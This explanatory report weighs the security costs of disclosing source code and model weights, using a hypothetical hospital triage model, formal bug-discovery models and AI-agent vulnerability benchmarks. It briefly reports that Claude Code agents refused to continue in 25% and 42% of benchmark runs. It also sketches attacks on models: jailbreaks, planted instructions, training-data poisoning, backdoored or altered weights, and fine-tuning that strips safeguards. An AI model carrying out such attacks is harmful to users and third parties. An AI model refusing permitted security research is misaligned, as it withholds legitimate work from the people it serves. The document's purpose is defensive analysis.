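# Security costs of disclosing source code or model weights to untrusted parties

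## What is disclosed, to whom, and who can be harmed

A developer discloses source code or model weights whenever someone outside its control obtains a readable copy, whether the developer published it, shared it with a contractor or auditor, or lost it through theft or a mistake. The recipient is untrusted if the developer cannot verify who they are and what they want, or could not enforce a promise they made.

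Disclosure has large benefits. For AI models, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists independent scrutiny, cheaper research and use where sensitive data must stay on site. But anyone who receives a copy of the code or weights can also search it for weaknesses, alter it, or pass on a version that harms whoever runs it next. How much harm this does depends on what the copy contains, how the recipient got it and who is exposed to it.

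For example, a hospital might build a program for booking appointments and a triage model, a language model that reads a patient's description of symptoms and suggests how soon the patient should see a doctor. It might then publish both so that other clinics can use them.

### Code, weights and data

The booking program exists as source code, which is the text that programmers write, and as a binary, which is the machine-readable program that a compiler produces from the source. Someone with only the binary can run the program and, with effort, work out parts of its logic. With the source, they could also read that logic directly, look for mistakes, change it and build a new version.

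A leak in March 2026 showed that releasing a finished program can also disclose its source code. Anthropic meant to ship only the finished version of its coding tool, Claude Code, but appears to have uploaded the original code as well, according to *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* in Fortune (Nolan, 2026). Companies usually scramble closed source code before they ship it, but the newsletter article *Inside Claude Code* reports that this release included a source map, a file that can be used to undo the scrambling. An outsider used it to recover more than 512,000 lines. Competitors could study how the tool directs the Claude model, but the leak did not include the model's weights, so they could not run their own copy.

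Weights are the numbers that determine what a model does, and they capture what it has learned (*Beyond the Binary*, 2026). Whoever holds the triage model's weights can run it without the hospital, examine its internals and fine-tune it (train it further to change its behaviour). Weights also account for most of the value of a leading commercial model. Such models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts. A thief who takes the weights gets the capabilities without doing the research (*AI Security Priorities*, 2026). Weights resemble a binary more than source code in that a holder can run and alter them but learns little from reading them about how the model will behave.

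*Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026), a study of transparency in language models, distinguishes two further things that go into a model: the training data and the pipeline, which is the code that filters the data, trains the model and evaluates it, along with the documentation. A well-funded holder of both can train a similar model, though almost never an identical one, because training involves randomness. An attacker may also learn from the data which languages the safety training barely covers, and can learn from the filtering code what a poisoned document must look like to get through. If the hospital trained its model on patients' letters, publishing those letters would harm the patients immediately, without an attack on any computer.

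Most models called "open source" are released without their training data or pipeline. "Open-weight" is a more accurate term for these models, which include the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. A smaller number, including OLMo from the research institute Ai2 and the Swiss model Apertus, are released with all or nearly all of their weights, data and pipeline.

Security researchers classify attackers by how much of a system they can see. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) defines white-box access as complete knowledge of a model and its parameters. An attacker with black-box access has no such knowledge and can only send inputs and see the outputs, sometimes with a limit on the number of attempts. A defence that holds against a white-box attacker also holds against a black-box one, but the reverse is not always true. Publishing a model's weights gives every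 attacker white-box access to it.

### How much control each form gives up

The mildest form of disclosure is supervised reading. The hospital invites a reviewer to its offices to read the booking program on a hospital computer, and the reviewer leaves with only what they remember. Developers of closed models can similarly let a government audit a model under a non-disclosure agreement, an option Zingg and colleagues mention.

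Providing a copy under contract goes further, because the recipient has the files. Some AI companies give weights to a few selected hosting firms on such terms. The developer knows who holds the copy and can sue if it spreads, but only after the damage is done, and only if the developer finds out. A gated download widens access to anyone whose application the developer approves. Its security depends on how well the developer checks applicants, and one careless or dishonest recipient is enough to put the files in general circulation.

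Publishing model weights lets anyone download them without the developer's approval. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, treats access to AI models as a spectrum and places the critical boundary at the point where the weights become publicly available. Before that point, a developer who runs the model on its own servers can still update filters, watch for abuse, cut off a user or shut down the service. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) adds rate limits and the investigation of abuse, and notes that the developer loses all of these controls over a downloaded copy. The developer also loses them over a copy it provides under a contract or through a gated release, but after publication it no longer knows how many copies exist or who has them.

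Theft and leaks come last because the developer doesn't choose when the files get out or what they contain. Before publishing, the hospital can remove passwords from the code and test how the triage model behaves after someone tampers with it. A thief takes whatever is there, and the hospital may not notice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that stolen weights could reach people with no reputation or licence to protect, without any of the mitigations that accompany a deliberate release. It also records that no theft of model weights had been confirmed and publicly documented as of December 2025. This ranking measures lost control, not total harm, because a thief who keeps the files private exposes them to far fewer people than a publisher does.

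Developers can move along this scale in steps. Tse and colleagues cite the release of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.AI, which co-wrote their framework. Vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then widened access through its own service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. A staged release gives the developer time to find problems while it can still act on them, but it doesn't change what happens once the weights are published.

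### Why nobody can take a copy back

A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot undo the release. Code and model hubs such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete files, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as a significant barrier to casual misuse. Deletion does not remove copies on private disks or other sites. Anthropic promptly withdrew the Claude Code package, but by then users had forked (copied) it more than 40,000 times.

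The hospital has the same difficulty getting corrections to copies. If it finds a dangerous error in its triage model, it can fix its own service the same day. But it cannot make other clinics install the new version, and a clinic that has fine-tuned the old one may find that the update no longer fits. Software has established update channels, and clinics running the booking program have a reason to use them because the flaw threatens their own patients. Zingg and colleagues observe that this incentive is absent for some weaknesses in models. For example, a person who wants the triage model to give harmful answers will keep the version that gives them.

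The hospital's inability to recall the model also protects the clinic, which can keep using its own copy even if the hospital or the hospital's government objects. Zingg and colleagues note that US export controls temporarily restricted access to two Anthropic models in 2026. Users of a downloaded model face no such interruption.

### Who bears the cost

The first group at risk is the discloser and the people who use its live systems. An attacker who finds a flaw in the published booking program can try to exploit it on the hospital's live website. An attacker can also practise on a private copy of the triage model for weeks, unobserved, until they find wording that fools it, then use that wording on the hospital's service. Other organisations' systems can also be at risk, because attacks that researchers develop on an open model sometimes work on closed ones.

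People who download copies face different problems. A clinic inherits every flaw in what it installs, and it may install something other than what the hospital published. It can also accidentally weaken the model's safeguards, the training or added software that makes it refuse harmful requests. Tse and colleagues report that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can have this effect. When many clinics build on one model, an error in that model appears in all their systems.

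Disclosure can also harm third parties who have no dealings with either artefact. A fraudster can use the booking program's code to build a convincing imitation of a clinic's website and collect patients' details. Someone who removes the safeguards from the triage model can ask it which doses are lethal and use the answer to harm a person with no connection to the hospital. Zingg and colleagues give the extreme case, in which an adversary learns from a manipulated model how to make a biological weapon.

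The division matters because the discloser makes the decision, but some of the harm falls on others. The hospital has a strong reason to consider attacks on its own website, and some reason to consider harm to the clinics, which will complain to it. Strangers harmed with a copy of the tool may never learn where it came from, so their losses are the easiest to leave out of the decision.

### Four kinds of adversary

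Zingg and colleagues distinguish attackers by their position in relation to the model, and match each to a familiar figure in software security.

The malicious user, also called the inference-time adversary, has no part in building the model and attacks it only through its inputs. This person may jailbreak the model, by phrasing requests so that it gives answers it should refuse, or may plant instructions in material that it will read on someone else's behalf. The outside poisoner, known in software as the supply-chain attacker, is also independent of the developer but corrupts the model itself, either by posting harmful text where developers collect training data or by redistributing altered weights as if they were the original. The malicious insider works for an honest organisation and must get past its reviews and access controls. The malicious developer is an organisation that aims to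 release a model that passes inspection but acts against its users.

| Adversary | With the booking program | With the triage model |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious user | Finds a flaw in the code and reads other patients' appointments on the live site | Hides an instruction in a referral letter so that the model marks the case as urgent |
| Outside poisoner or redistributor | Uploads a near-identical copy that forwards patients' details | Posts altered weights under the hospital's name |
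| Malicious insider | Adds a secret login before release | Adds training examples that teach the model to play down certain symptoms |
| Malicious developer | Publishes clean source code but ships a different binary | Releases a model that passes its tests and steers patients to the hospital's paid services |

In the upper two rows the hospital has reason to distrust strangers, and in the lower two the clinics have reason to distrust the hospital or someone inside it. Openness might ease one of these problems while worsening the other. Zingg and colleagues argue that publishing source code can help against all four adversaries, but that publishing a model does not. The main reason they give is that outsiders can rebuild a program from its source and compare the result, but cannot practically do the same for a large model.

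The categories also overlap in practice. Open weights let a malicious user retrain the model instead of only prompting it. Few people have the skill to do this with the largest models, but as Tse and colleagues note, one capable team can remove the safeguards and re-release the model for ordinary users to download.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

Discussions of disclosure often appeal to a rule that August Kerckhoffs published in 1883 as one of six requirements for military ciphers. Under this rule, the system must not depend on secrecy, so that an enemy could steal it without causing trouble. Claude Shannon later put it as "the enemy knows the system". *Kerckhoffs’ Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern version, that "the security of a cryptosystem must lie in the choice of its keys ..." and that designers should treat everything else, including the algorithm, as public knowledge.

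A booking program meets the principle's design standard if a stranger who knows all of its code still cannot see an appointment without the right password. Publishing a program does not make it secure. A badly built program keeps its flaws, and more people know where they are. The principle does not forbid secrecy either. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin, quoted in an online article also titled *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, saw nothing wrong with hiding a design as an extra obstacle, so long as nobody relies on it. British codebreakers faced such an obstacle with the German Enigma machine because they did not know how its keyboard connected to its rotors.

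People often conflate Kerckhoffs's principle with the claim that open discussion exposes weaknesses the original authors missed. *Security Through Obscurity Dangerous* (Bellovin and Bush, 2002) makes that claim explicitly. The claim fails for any program that nobody reviews, whereas the principle would hold even if no outsider ever looked at a design.

Every system has to keep something secret, and Princeton CITP's *Security by Obscurity* argues that what matters is which secrets a designer relies on. Carlini and colleagues offer two tests for machine learning. A legitimate secret must be easy to replace if it leaks, and an attacker who queries the system must be unable to extract it. The password to the hospital's appointment database can pass both, since staff can change it in minutes and the old one stops working. The triage model's weights fail the first test because replacing them means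 training again, and the old copy keeps working for whoever has it.

Applying the rule to models raises another difficulty. A cipher's defender keeps the key, and the enemy needs it to read the message. *AI Security Priorities* notes that many of a model's safeguards are in the weights themselves, so anyone who downloads the triage model also gets those safeguards and can spend as long as they like trying to defeat them. The hospital should still follow Kerckhoffs when it builds its live services, but the principle doesn't protect it against someone who misuses a private copy of the model, because the hospital holds no key to that copy.

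## The argument that open code helps attackers and defenders equally

Programmers know Bellovin and Bush's claim, that open discussion exposes weaknesses the original authors missed, as the "many eyes" argument. Its best-known wording is by Eric Raymond, a programmer and essayist: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." If the hospital publishes its booking program, students, hobbyists and engineers at other clinics could look for bugs in it. *The Mathematics of Obscurity* (Härtig, Hamann and Roitzsch, 2010) recounts an example that supporters often cite. The database system Interbase contained a secret login for years, and it was discovered shortly after the project published its source code.

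Opponents reply that attackers can read the code too. They add that most users of open software never look at the code, and that people rely on software immediately, whereas scientists wait for reviewers before relying on a result. Härtig and colleagues point out that both sides assume source code makes bugs easier to find. The two sides disagree about whether attackers or defenders gain more from it.

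Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, argued in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) that under standard assumptions, open code helps attackers and defenders equally, because anything that makes bugs easier or harder to find affects both equally. He restated this result in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* and spent most of that paper on how the real world departs from the ideal.

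### How failures fall as testing continues

The theorem comes from reliability growth theory, which engineers use to predict how often a program will fail after a given amount of testing. In the 1980s E. N. Adams studied the bug history of IBM's mainframe operating systems and found that reliability grows slowly. For a large program to average 100,000 hours between failures, developers must test it for at least 100,000 hours.

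Random testing removes any single bug quickly. If bug i causes Eᵢ failures per hour of testing, its chance of surviving t hours undetected is e^(−Eᵢt), where e is about 2.718. A bug that causes a failure once every ten hours on average has a 37% chance of surviving ten hours of testing, and less than one chance in 20,000 of surviving a hundred.

Now suppose that developers fix each bug as soon as a test triggers it, and add no new ones. Only the survivors can cause later failures. The program's expected failure rate after t hours is therefore a sum over all the bugs, in which each bug's failure rate is multiplied by its chance of having survived:

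E(t) = Σ Eᵢ · e^(−Eᵢt)

Anderson's main text omits the first Eᵢ from this sum. Without it, the sum adds up only the survival chances, which gives the expected number of bugs left rather than how often they cause failures. *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species* (Brady, Anderson and Ball, 1999), the source of Anderson's proof, keeps the two quantities separate. The integral in Anderson's appendix also includes the weight, so the omission looks like a slip in one line and doesn't affect the result.

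Bishop and Bloomfield (1996), in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, explain why the weighted sum falls so slowly. After 1,000 hours of testing, a bug that used to appear every ten hours is almost certainly gone. A bug that appears once in 100,000 hours is probably still there, but it rarely causes a failure. A bug that appears about once in 1,000 hours contributes most to the expected failure rate, because it has a 37% chance of having survived and still causes failures fairly often. After t hours, no bug can contribute more than 1/(et) expected failures per hour, so N bugs together contribute at most N/(et).

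Getting from this ceiling to an estimate takes a further premise about the mix of common and rare bugs. If every tenfold range of failure rates contains about the same number of bugs, then the density of bugs at failure rate ε is K/ε, for some constant K that reflects how good the code was to begin with. The weight ε cancels the ε in the density:

∫ ε · (K/ε) · e^(−εt) dε = K ∫ e^(−εt) dε = K/t

Doubling the testing time therefore halves the failure rate. Brady and colleagues derive the failure rate K/t from a more general argument borrowed from thermodynamics, then infer this mix of bugs from that rate. They report that the mix matches Adams's measurements, most closely for the rarer bugs.

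### Why hiding the source makes no difference in the ideal case

Suppose hiding the source code makes every bug λ times harder to find. Anderson cites an estimate that λ is between 3 and 5 for mature systems. Testers and attackers without the source would then both trigger bug i at rate Eᵢ/λ instead of Eᵢ.

If everyone has worked without the source from the start, t hours of testing have removed only as many bugs as t/λ hours with the source would have. The attacker finds each surviving bug λ times more slowly, but there are more of them to find. The two effects cancel:

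Σ (Eᵢ/λ) · e^(−Eᵢt/λ) = (1/λ) · K/(t/λ) = K/t

If the testers had the source and only the attacker lacks it, testing has its full effect and the attacker's success rate drops to K/(λt). When λ is 5, that is a fifth of the rate for an open program. Anderson states this result correctly, but the printed sum has t/λ in the exponent, which would be right only if the testers also lacked the source.

Anderson argues that software companies get little of this advantage, even though their staff can read the code and outsiders cannot, because staff do only a small part of the testing. A company might have dozens of testers work on the source for months, then send the program to tens of thousands of outside beta testers who have only the binary. Even if the outsiders find bugs a hundred times more slowly, their combined effort soon outweighs that of the staff, so most of the testing is done without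 the source, as an attacker would have to do it.

The formula also covers theft. If testers have worked without the source and an attacker obtains it, the failure rate rises to λK/t, which is five times the usual rate when λ is 5. Publishing a program that has long been closed has the same immediate effect, but it also speeds up outside testing. After 10,000 hours of closed testing, the program has had the equivalent of 2,000 open hours, so another 8,000 hours of open testing would bring the failure rate back to where it was. The developer has to fix many more bugs during that period, which Anderson thinks might sometimes justify staying closed. If a thief keeps the code private, outside testing doesn't speed up and the attacker's advantage persists.

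The effects cancel only if the failure rate falls as 1/t. Bishop and Bloomfield show that for some other mixes of bugs, including one with fewer very rare bugs, the failure rate eventually falls as 1/t². In the same calculation, this makes the closed program λ times worse than the open one after long testing, because secrecy has hindered its testers more than its attackers. But secrecy helps very early in testing, before the failure rate has begun to fall.

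### Where the assumptions fail

Anderson assumes that a program has enough bugs for statistics to apply, that the bugs are independent and identically distributed, that people discover them at random, and that developers fix them immediately. A small program such as the hospital's may have too few bugs to meet the first assumption.

The assumption that flaws are discovered independently has some support. Anderson cites Eric Rescorla, who studied vulnerability databases and found that finding flaws reduces the number left in a product very slowly, as the K/t law predicts. But one discovery can lead to many others. Banks had used cryptographic processors to protect cash-machine PINs for some twenty years, and few people outside the payment industry had paid attention to them. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, more soon followed, and the technology became largely ineffective.

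Correlated bugs can help defenders too. When most reported operating system flaws were stack overflows, in which oversized input overwrites part of a program's memory, toolmakers could build protections against the whole class. AI may make discoveries more correlated because, according to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), it finds memory-safety flaws most easily and developers aim their searches at them.

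People concentrate on new code or on the features they know, rather than searching at random. Brady and colleagues observe that a program can seem reliable to one tester, and then the next quickly finds important bugs in it. AI models also differ in what they find. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) reports that for 77 of 110 findings, another model had inspected the same function and reported no bug there.

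Attackers could have an advantage because they can concentrate on one part of the code, while defenders have to cover all of it. Anderson compares them to bandits in the Wild West, who can gather to rob any one bank while the sheriff has to guard every bank. For example, few volunteers will study Linux's smartcard drivers as closely as a hostile government might. But if bugs are scattered at random, no part of the code is a better target than any other, so Anderson considers a different problem more important.

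If a system has a million bugs, each of which appears once in a billion hours, together they cause a failure about every thousand hours, so an attacker needs roughly that long to find one. A defender who spends a million hours will find about a thousand bugs, but has only about a 0.1% chance of having found the one the attacker uses. This imbalance arises whenever a program has many rare bugs, whether its code is open or secret, so helping both sides equally can still leave the attacker far ahead.

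The least realistic assumption is that bugs are fixed immediately. Adams found that IBM fixed bugs the eighth time customers reported them. Bishop and Bloomfield calculate that their upper bound on the failure rate rises by a factor of d if each bug has to cause d failures before anyone fixes it. Many customers also delay installing updates because they fear breaking something that works. Pesoli (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, argues that checking and patching bugs, not only finding them, is now the bottleneck.

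Even where all four conditions hold, K/t describes only the long run. When a researcher publishes a new kind of attack, anyone can read the Linux source to see whether it applies, but building a working attack on closed Windows takes longer. Anderson thought that these temporary effects might dominate network security, because most attacks at the time used flaws that already had patches.

Anderson suggests that openness may also improve code and testing, because programmers write more carefully when strangers will read their work, and users of open programs may report problems more effectively. He notes that Windows and Linux each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year, although Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users and so should have had far more testing. He infers that better code or better testing made up the difference for Linux. This is weak evidence, because a program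 with more users also attracts more people who look for flaws and report them.

The theorem has not predicted well. Härtig and colleagues report that Alhazmi and Malaiya compared several models with data from real systems and found that Anderson's fit worst.

### A race to find the same bug

Härtig and colleagues object that Anderson treats attackers and defenders as passive observers who wait for bugs to appear. In their model, both sides actively search for bugs. Defenders always have the source code, so withholding it from the public handicaps only the attackers. An attacker also needs just one bug, while the defenders have to deal with all of them.

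In their introductory version, each person looks at the program once. Let p be an attacker's chance of finding a particular bug, e the number of bugs (no longer the constant 2.718) and a the number of attackers. One attacker finds some bug with probability ep and fails with probability 1 − ep. All of them fail with probability (1 − ep)^a, so the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − ep)^a

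Suppose the booking program has 3 bugs and 100 attackers, each with a 0.001 chance of finding a given bug. The probability that at least one attacker finds a bug is then 1 − 0.997^100, or about 26%. If hiding the source makes each bug five times harder to find, the probability falls to about 6%.

Equally skilled defenders do much worse. A hundred of them have less than a 0.1% chance of collectively finding all three bugs. It takes about a thousand defenders to reach 25%, which is roughly the chance that a hundred attackers have of finding at least one bug. Adding reviewers also brings diminishing returns, which limits the "many eyes" argument. A thousand defenders have a 63% chance of finding one particular bug, and a second thousand raises that only to 86%.

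Härtig and colleagues consider this version too crude, because real defenders only have to find each bug before an attacker does, not find every bug in one attempt. The full model is therefore a race over many rounds, such as days, in which everyone searches once per round. For a given bug, let P be the chance that at least one attacker finds it in a round, and Q the chance that at least one defender does. If both sides find it in the same round, the attackers win, since they can use a rough exploit immediately while the defenders must test a fix and get users to install it.

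In any round, then, the attackers win with probability P and the defenders with probability Q(1 − P). Otherwise the race continues. The defenders' chance of winning in the end is their share of the two:

Q(1 − P) / (Q(1 − P) + P)

If there are several independent bugs, the defenders must win the race for each one, so this figure is raised to the power of the number of bugs. The table applies the formula to the booking program, with the same 3 bugs, 100 attackers and fivefold handicap. Each defender has a 0.001 chance per round of finding a given bug.

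| Source code | Defenders | Chance that defenders find all three bugs first |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 100 | 11% |
| Open | 1,000 | 63% |
| Open | Unlimited | 74% |
| Closed | 100 | 56% |
| Closed | 400 | 84% |

In this example, opening the program is disastrous if it attracts no reviewers. If it attracts 900, opening it is better than keeping it closed with a staff of 100. But a closed program with 400 skilled staff is more secure than an open one with any number of volunteer reviewers.

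That last result follows from an upper bound, which Härtig and colleagues count among their surprising results. Even if the defenders are certain to find a bug in the first round, they lose if an attacker also finds it in that round. Their chance of winning therefore cannot exceed 1 − P for one bug, or (1 − P)^e for e bugs.

The upper bound comes from the rule about ties, so it depends on how long a round lasts. If each round were a tenth as long, with a tenth of the chance of success, the upper bound for the open booking program would rise from 74% to 97%. The bound is realistic only to the extent that attackers can exploit a bug faster than defenders can fix it, so the length of a round should reflect that head start.

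Härtig and colleagues also try figures closer to a large real project: a million lines of code, 15 security bugs and 500 attackers. Each defender has a 0.001% chance per round of finding a given bug. If having the source makes searching ten times easier, a closed program needs 1,455 defenders for a 60% chance that they find every bug before the attackers do, and an open one needs 15,630. If everyone's chance rises to 0.005%, the open program's defenders have at most a 69% chance of finding every bug first, however many there are.

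They conclude that obscurity can effectively deter attackers, but they don't conclude that developers should abandon open source. Their model covers only how people discover bugs. It leaves out malicious insiders and companies that delay fixing flaws they know about. Open code also lets a government or a clinic check a program without trusting the developer.

The disagreement with Anderson is partly about who tests closed software. Anderson assumes that outsiders without the source do most of the testing, so closing the source slows testers and attackers equally. Härtig and colleagues count only staff who have the source, which in Anderson's model means attackers succeed at a rate of K/(λt). Anderson's assumption is more plausible for a mass-market product with thousands of beta testers. The hospital's booking program has few outside testers, so the race model is closer to its situation.

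### What attackers and defenders learn from disclosure

In both models, the difficulty of finding a bug is a given. Peter Swire, a law professor and former privacy official in the Clinton administration, asked what determines how long a secret stays useful in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001). He uses the example of a pit covered by leaves. It may catch the first trespasser, but anyone who survives the fall, or sees it, will walk round the pit next time. Secrecy therefore works best against a first attack and loses value as attackers make more attempts, learn more from each one and share what they learn.

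Ordinary software does badly on all three counts. Swire imagines a program with twelve possible ways in, eleven of which make it freeze permanently. A hacker with only one copy would probably freeze it on the first try, but one with many copies can try every route and post the answer online. By contrast, a hidden camera can film a hundred burglars without any of them learning where it is. Swire would therefore keep the details of intrusion detection secret even where the design of a firewall is public.

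In a 2004 article, summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire weighed how much disclosure helps attackers against how much it helps defenders. The resulting model has four situations, shown here with examples from the hospital.

| | Little help to attackers | Much help to attackers |
|---|---|---|
| **Much help to defenders** | Open source: a standard encryption method that attackers already know and experts can improve | Information sharing: details of a new flaw that other clinics need to fix |
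| **Little help to defenders** | Public domain: facts that anyone can look up | Military: the positions of hidden alarm sensors |

According to the Cybersecurity Wiki summary, people who say there is "no security through obscurity" assume that they are in the open-source cell, where disclosure barely helps attackers, leads to better defences and spreads those defences to others. Disclosure is most useful when many outside organisations run the software and nobody can inform only the friendly ones or order them to install a fix. The booking program meets these conditions once other clinics use it, but the settings that protect the hospital's own server do not, because its staff can change them without telling anyone else.

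In *Re: Security & Obscurity*, a message to the Full Disclosure mailing list, Dave Aitel (2004) questioned how far secrecy could limit what attackers learn, since they can run a program as many times as necessary. Swire replied that this is not always possible when the program runs on somebody else's system. Both points apply to the hospital, because attackers can practise freely on a downloaded copy of the program but have only limited access to the live website.

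*Swire on Disclosure*, a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, raises the more practical problem that defenders can't easily estimate how much attackers learn from each attempt. If defenders guess too low, they will rely on keeping something secret that attackers already know. Swire agreed in a reply that this amount is often hard to estimate.

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* offers some evidence on a related kind of disclosure, the announcement of a known flaw. It compared attacks on fully disclosed flaws with attacks on flaws disclosed to a limited group, and found that full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more targets, and raised the risk of a first attack. But according to a summary from the London School of Economics (LSE), the total number of attacks was about the same, because attacks on fully disclosed flaws also ended sooner.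 Defenders probably reacted faster too. This matches the information-sharing cell, in which both sides gain a lot. The finding is weaker evidence about publishing source code, since readers of the code still have to find the flaw.

A developer's choice to disclose or withhold is also not good evidence of which cell it is in. In a later article, summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, Swire separates the security motive for disclosure from the competitive one. A company may hide its code to protect a trade secret, or publish an interface to attract customers, whatever the effect on security.

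### What researchers would need to measure

To apply the equivalence theorem to a particular program, researchers would need to know how much the source speeds up attackers and testers separately, and what share of the testing was done without it. They would also need to check whether failures fall as 1/t. Anderson proposes studying a program that has split into an open and a closed version. Both versions would start with the same bugs, so a later difference in reliability would be easier to attribute to openness if researchers could account for differences in new code and in the number of users.

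To apply the race model, researchers need to know how many people actually search the code, which may be far fewer than the number who could. Härtig and colleagues found no conclusive studies of how many attackers a project faces, so their figure of 500 is a guess. Researchers also need to know each side's chance of success and the time from discovery to a working exploit or an installed fix. Without that time, they cannot calculate the upper bound on the defenders' chances.

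Swire's model lacks measurements of how much an attacker learns per attempt, how fast that knowledge spreads and how much publication improves the defence. Swire's interviews with security experts suggested that knowledge often spreads surprisingly slowly, partly because many attackers follow a script and get stuck when one step fails. Improvements in defence must be measured separately, because skill at repair can't be inferred from skill at attack. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) found that AI models' repair scores were higher than their attack scores in two nonpublic software environments and lower in three.

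## How much source code adds when the attacker uses AI

Both models of open and closed code depend on how much harder it is to find a flaw without the source. Anderson's figure of three to five times dates from when people did most of the searching. AI agents, which are language models that can run tools and act on the results over many steps, now do much of it. If they read machine code almost as well as source code, hiding the source protects a program less than it used to.

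The value of source code to an attacker should be measured as the extra success it brings, compared with having only the binary or only access to the running service. If the hospital turns its booking program into a phone app, anyone who installs the app has the binary, so the source adds only what can't be learned from the binary. If patients reach the program only through a website, outsiders have neither the source nor the binary, and disclosing the source should add more. Most of the evidence is about attackers who already have the binary.

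### Thirteen apps with and without source

*MOBILECYBENCH* (Zhang, Huang et al., 2026) tests AI agents on the same task with and without source code. The benchmark contains 13 open-source Android apps and 495 probes, which automatically check whether an attack has broken one of an app's security guarantees. For example, the Home Assistant app can unlock a front door when its owner's phone arrives home, so no other app should be able to change the phone's recorded location. A probe reads that location after the attack and counts the attack as successful if the location has changed. Because probes check for harm rather than a particular flaw, they can detect flaws that nobody has reported. The project found 23 such flaws, and the apps' maintainers have confirmed 12 of them.

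The five agents attacked from two positions. In one, the victim has installed the attacker's malicious app on the same phone as the target app. In the other, the attacker works remotely with an ordinary account on the target app's server. In half of the tests, the agents received only an obfuscated (scrambled) app, and in the other half they also received its source code. Each agent had two attempts per test, with two hours for each, and a test counted as a success if either attempt triggered a probe.

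The source raised the agents' success from 36 of 125 tests (28.8%) to 41 of 125 (32.8%).

| Agent | Malicious app, no source (13 apps) | Malicious app, with source | Remote attacker, no source (12 apps) | Remote attacker, with source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode with GPT-5.5 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| OpenCode with GPT-5.6-Sol | 7 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| OpenCode with GLM-5.2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
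| Claude Code with Opus 5 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| All agents | 26 of 65 | 27 of 65 | 10 of 60 | 14 of 60 |

Four of the five extra successes came from the remote position. Two of those four used a flaw in the ownCloud app that had been public since 2023. The agents with source code also had open internet access. In one of the two ownCloud runs, the agent fetched the public advisory for the flaw, and in the other, the agent mentioned the flaw's identifier. The source code may have contributed little to either success, and excluding both would reduce the gain to three tests in 125.

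Source code had a larger effect on the variety of flaws the agents found. They found 17 distinct flaws with it and 12 without it. Seven of these appeared only in runs with source, and two only in runs without. This variety matters less to an attacker, who needs only one flaw, than to defenders, who have to fix them all.

Thirteen apps are too few to measure the size of the effect precisely. When Zhang and colleagues resampled the apps to see how much the result depended on which ones were chosen, the 95% interval for the success rate without source ran from 14.4% to 46.2%. Repeating the experiment could also easily shift the totals by several tests, because 11 of the 36 successes without source came on only one of the two attempts. The results are evidence against source making these agents several times more successful on apps like these, but they are too imprecise to show whether it gives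 a small advantage or none.

Zhang and colleagues say their comparison is not a controlled test of cause and effect. The agents with source also had an unscrambled app and an open network, which would exaggerate the benefit of the source. Other features of the experiment would make the benefit look smaller. All 13 apps are open source, so an agent that wasn't given the source may still have learned some of it in training, which could not happen with the hospital's private code. The two Claude Code agents also refused to continue in 25% and 42% of their runs, which may have cancelled some of the benefit.

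The four-point gain also doesn't measure Anderson's λ, the factor by which hiding the source slows the search. An agent that finds a flaw in 20 minutes with the source and 100 minutes without it succeeds both times, even though λ would be 5. To estimate λ, researchers would need to compare how long agents take to find the same flaw with and without the source.

### How well agents read machine code

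*Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa et al., 2026) offers a cleaner comparison, although it measures how well agents understand a program, not whether they can attack it. Nine models analyzed two small puzzle programs using a decompiler, a tool that turns a binary into an approximation of its source. The researchers scored each model's written explanation out of seven. They then changed the tool to return the original source for each function a model requested, and left everything else the same.

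Across the nine models, source code raised the average score by 0.80 points on one program and 0.58 on the other. For the three leading commercial models together, the change was not statistically significant on either program. This is limited evidence that source doesn't help them, because GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 already averaged 6.8 and 6.6 out of seven on the first program and had almost no room to improve. The group's average on that program still rose by about one point, and most of the rise must have come from the third model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had averaged only 2.2. Source most likely helps models that struggle with decompiled code and adds little for models that already understand the program. GLM-5.2, the weakest agent in MobileCybench, fits this pattern, since source raised its successes with a malicious app from two to four.

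Better tools can substitute for source code. When Doria and colleagues gave the models the whole decompiled program at once, instead of having them request it piece by piece, the average score on the first program rose by 2.09 points, more than twice the gain from source code. This works only if the program fits within the amount of text a model can take in. Depending on the type of program, between 1.9% and 39.1% of real programs were too large even for models that can take in a million tokens (words or parts of words).

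The researchers also had records of 48 people working on the same two programs. The three best models, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3, understood the programs about as well as the ten best people, in about 11 minutes. The people took 75 minutes on one program and 47 on the other. Hiding the source has always protected software partly because attackers needed skilled labour to read the binary, and agents reduce the need for that labour.

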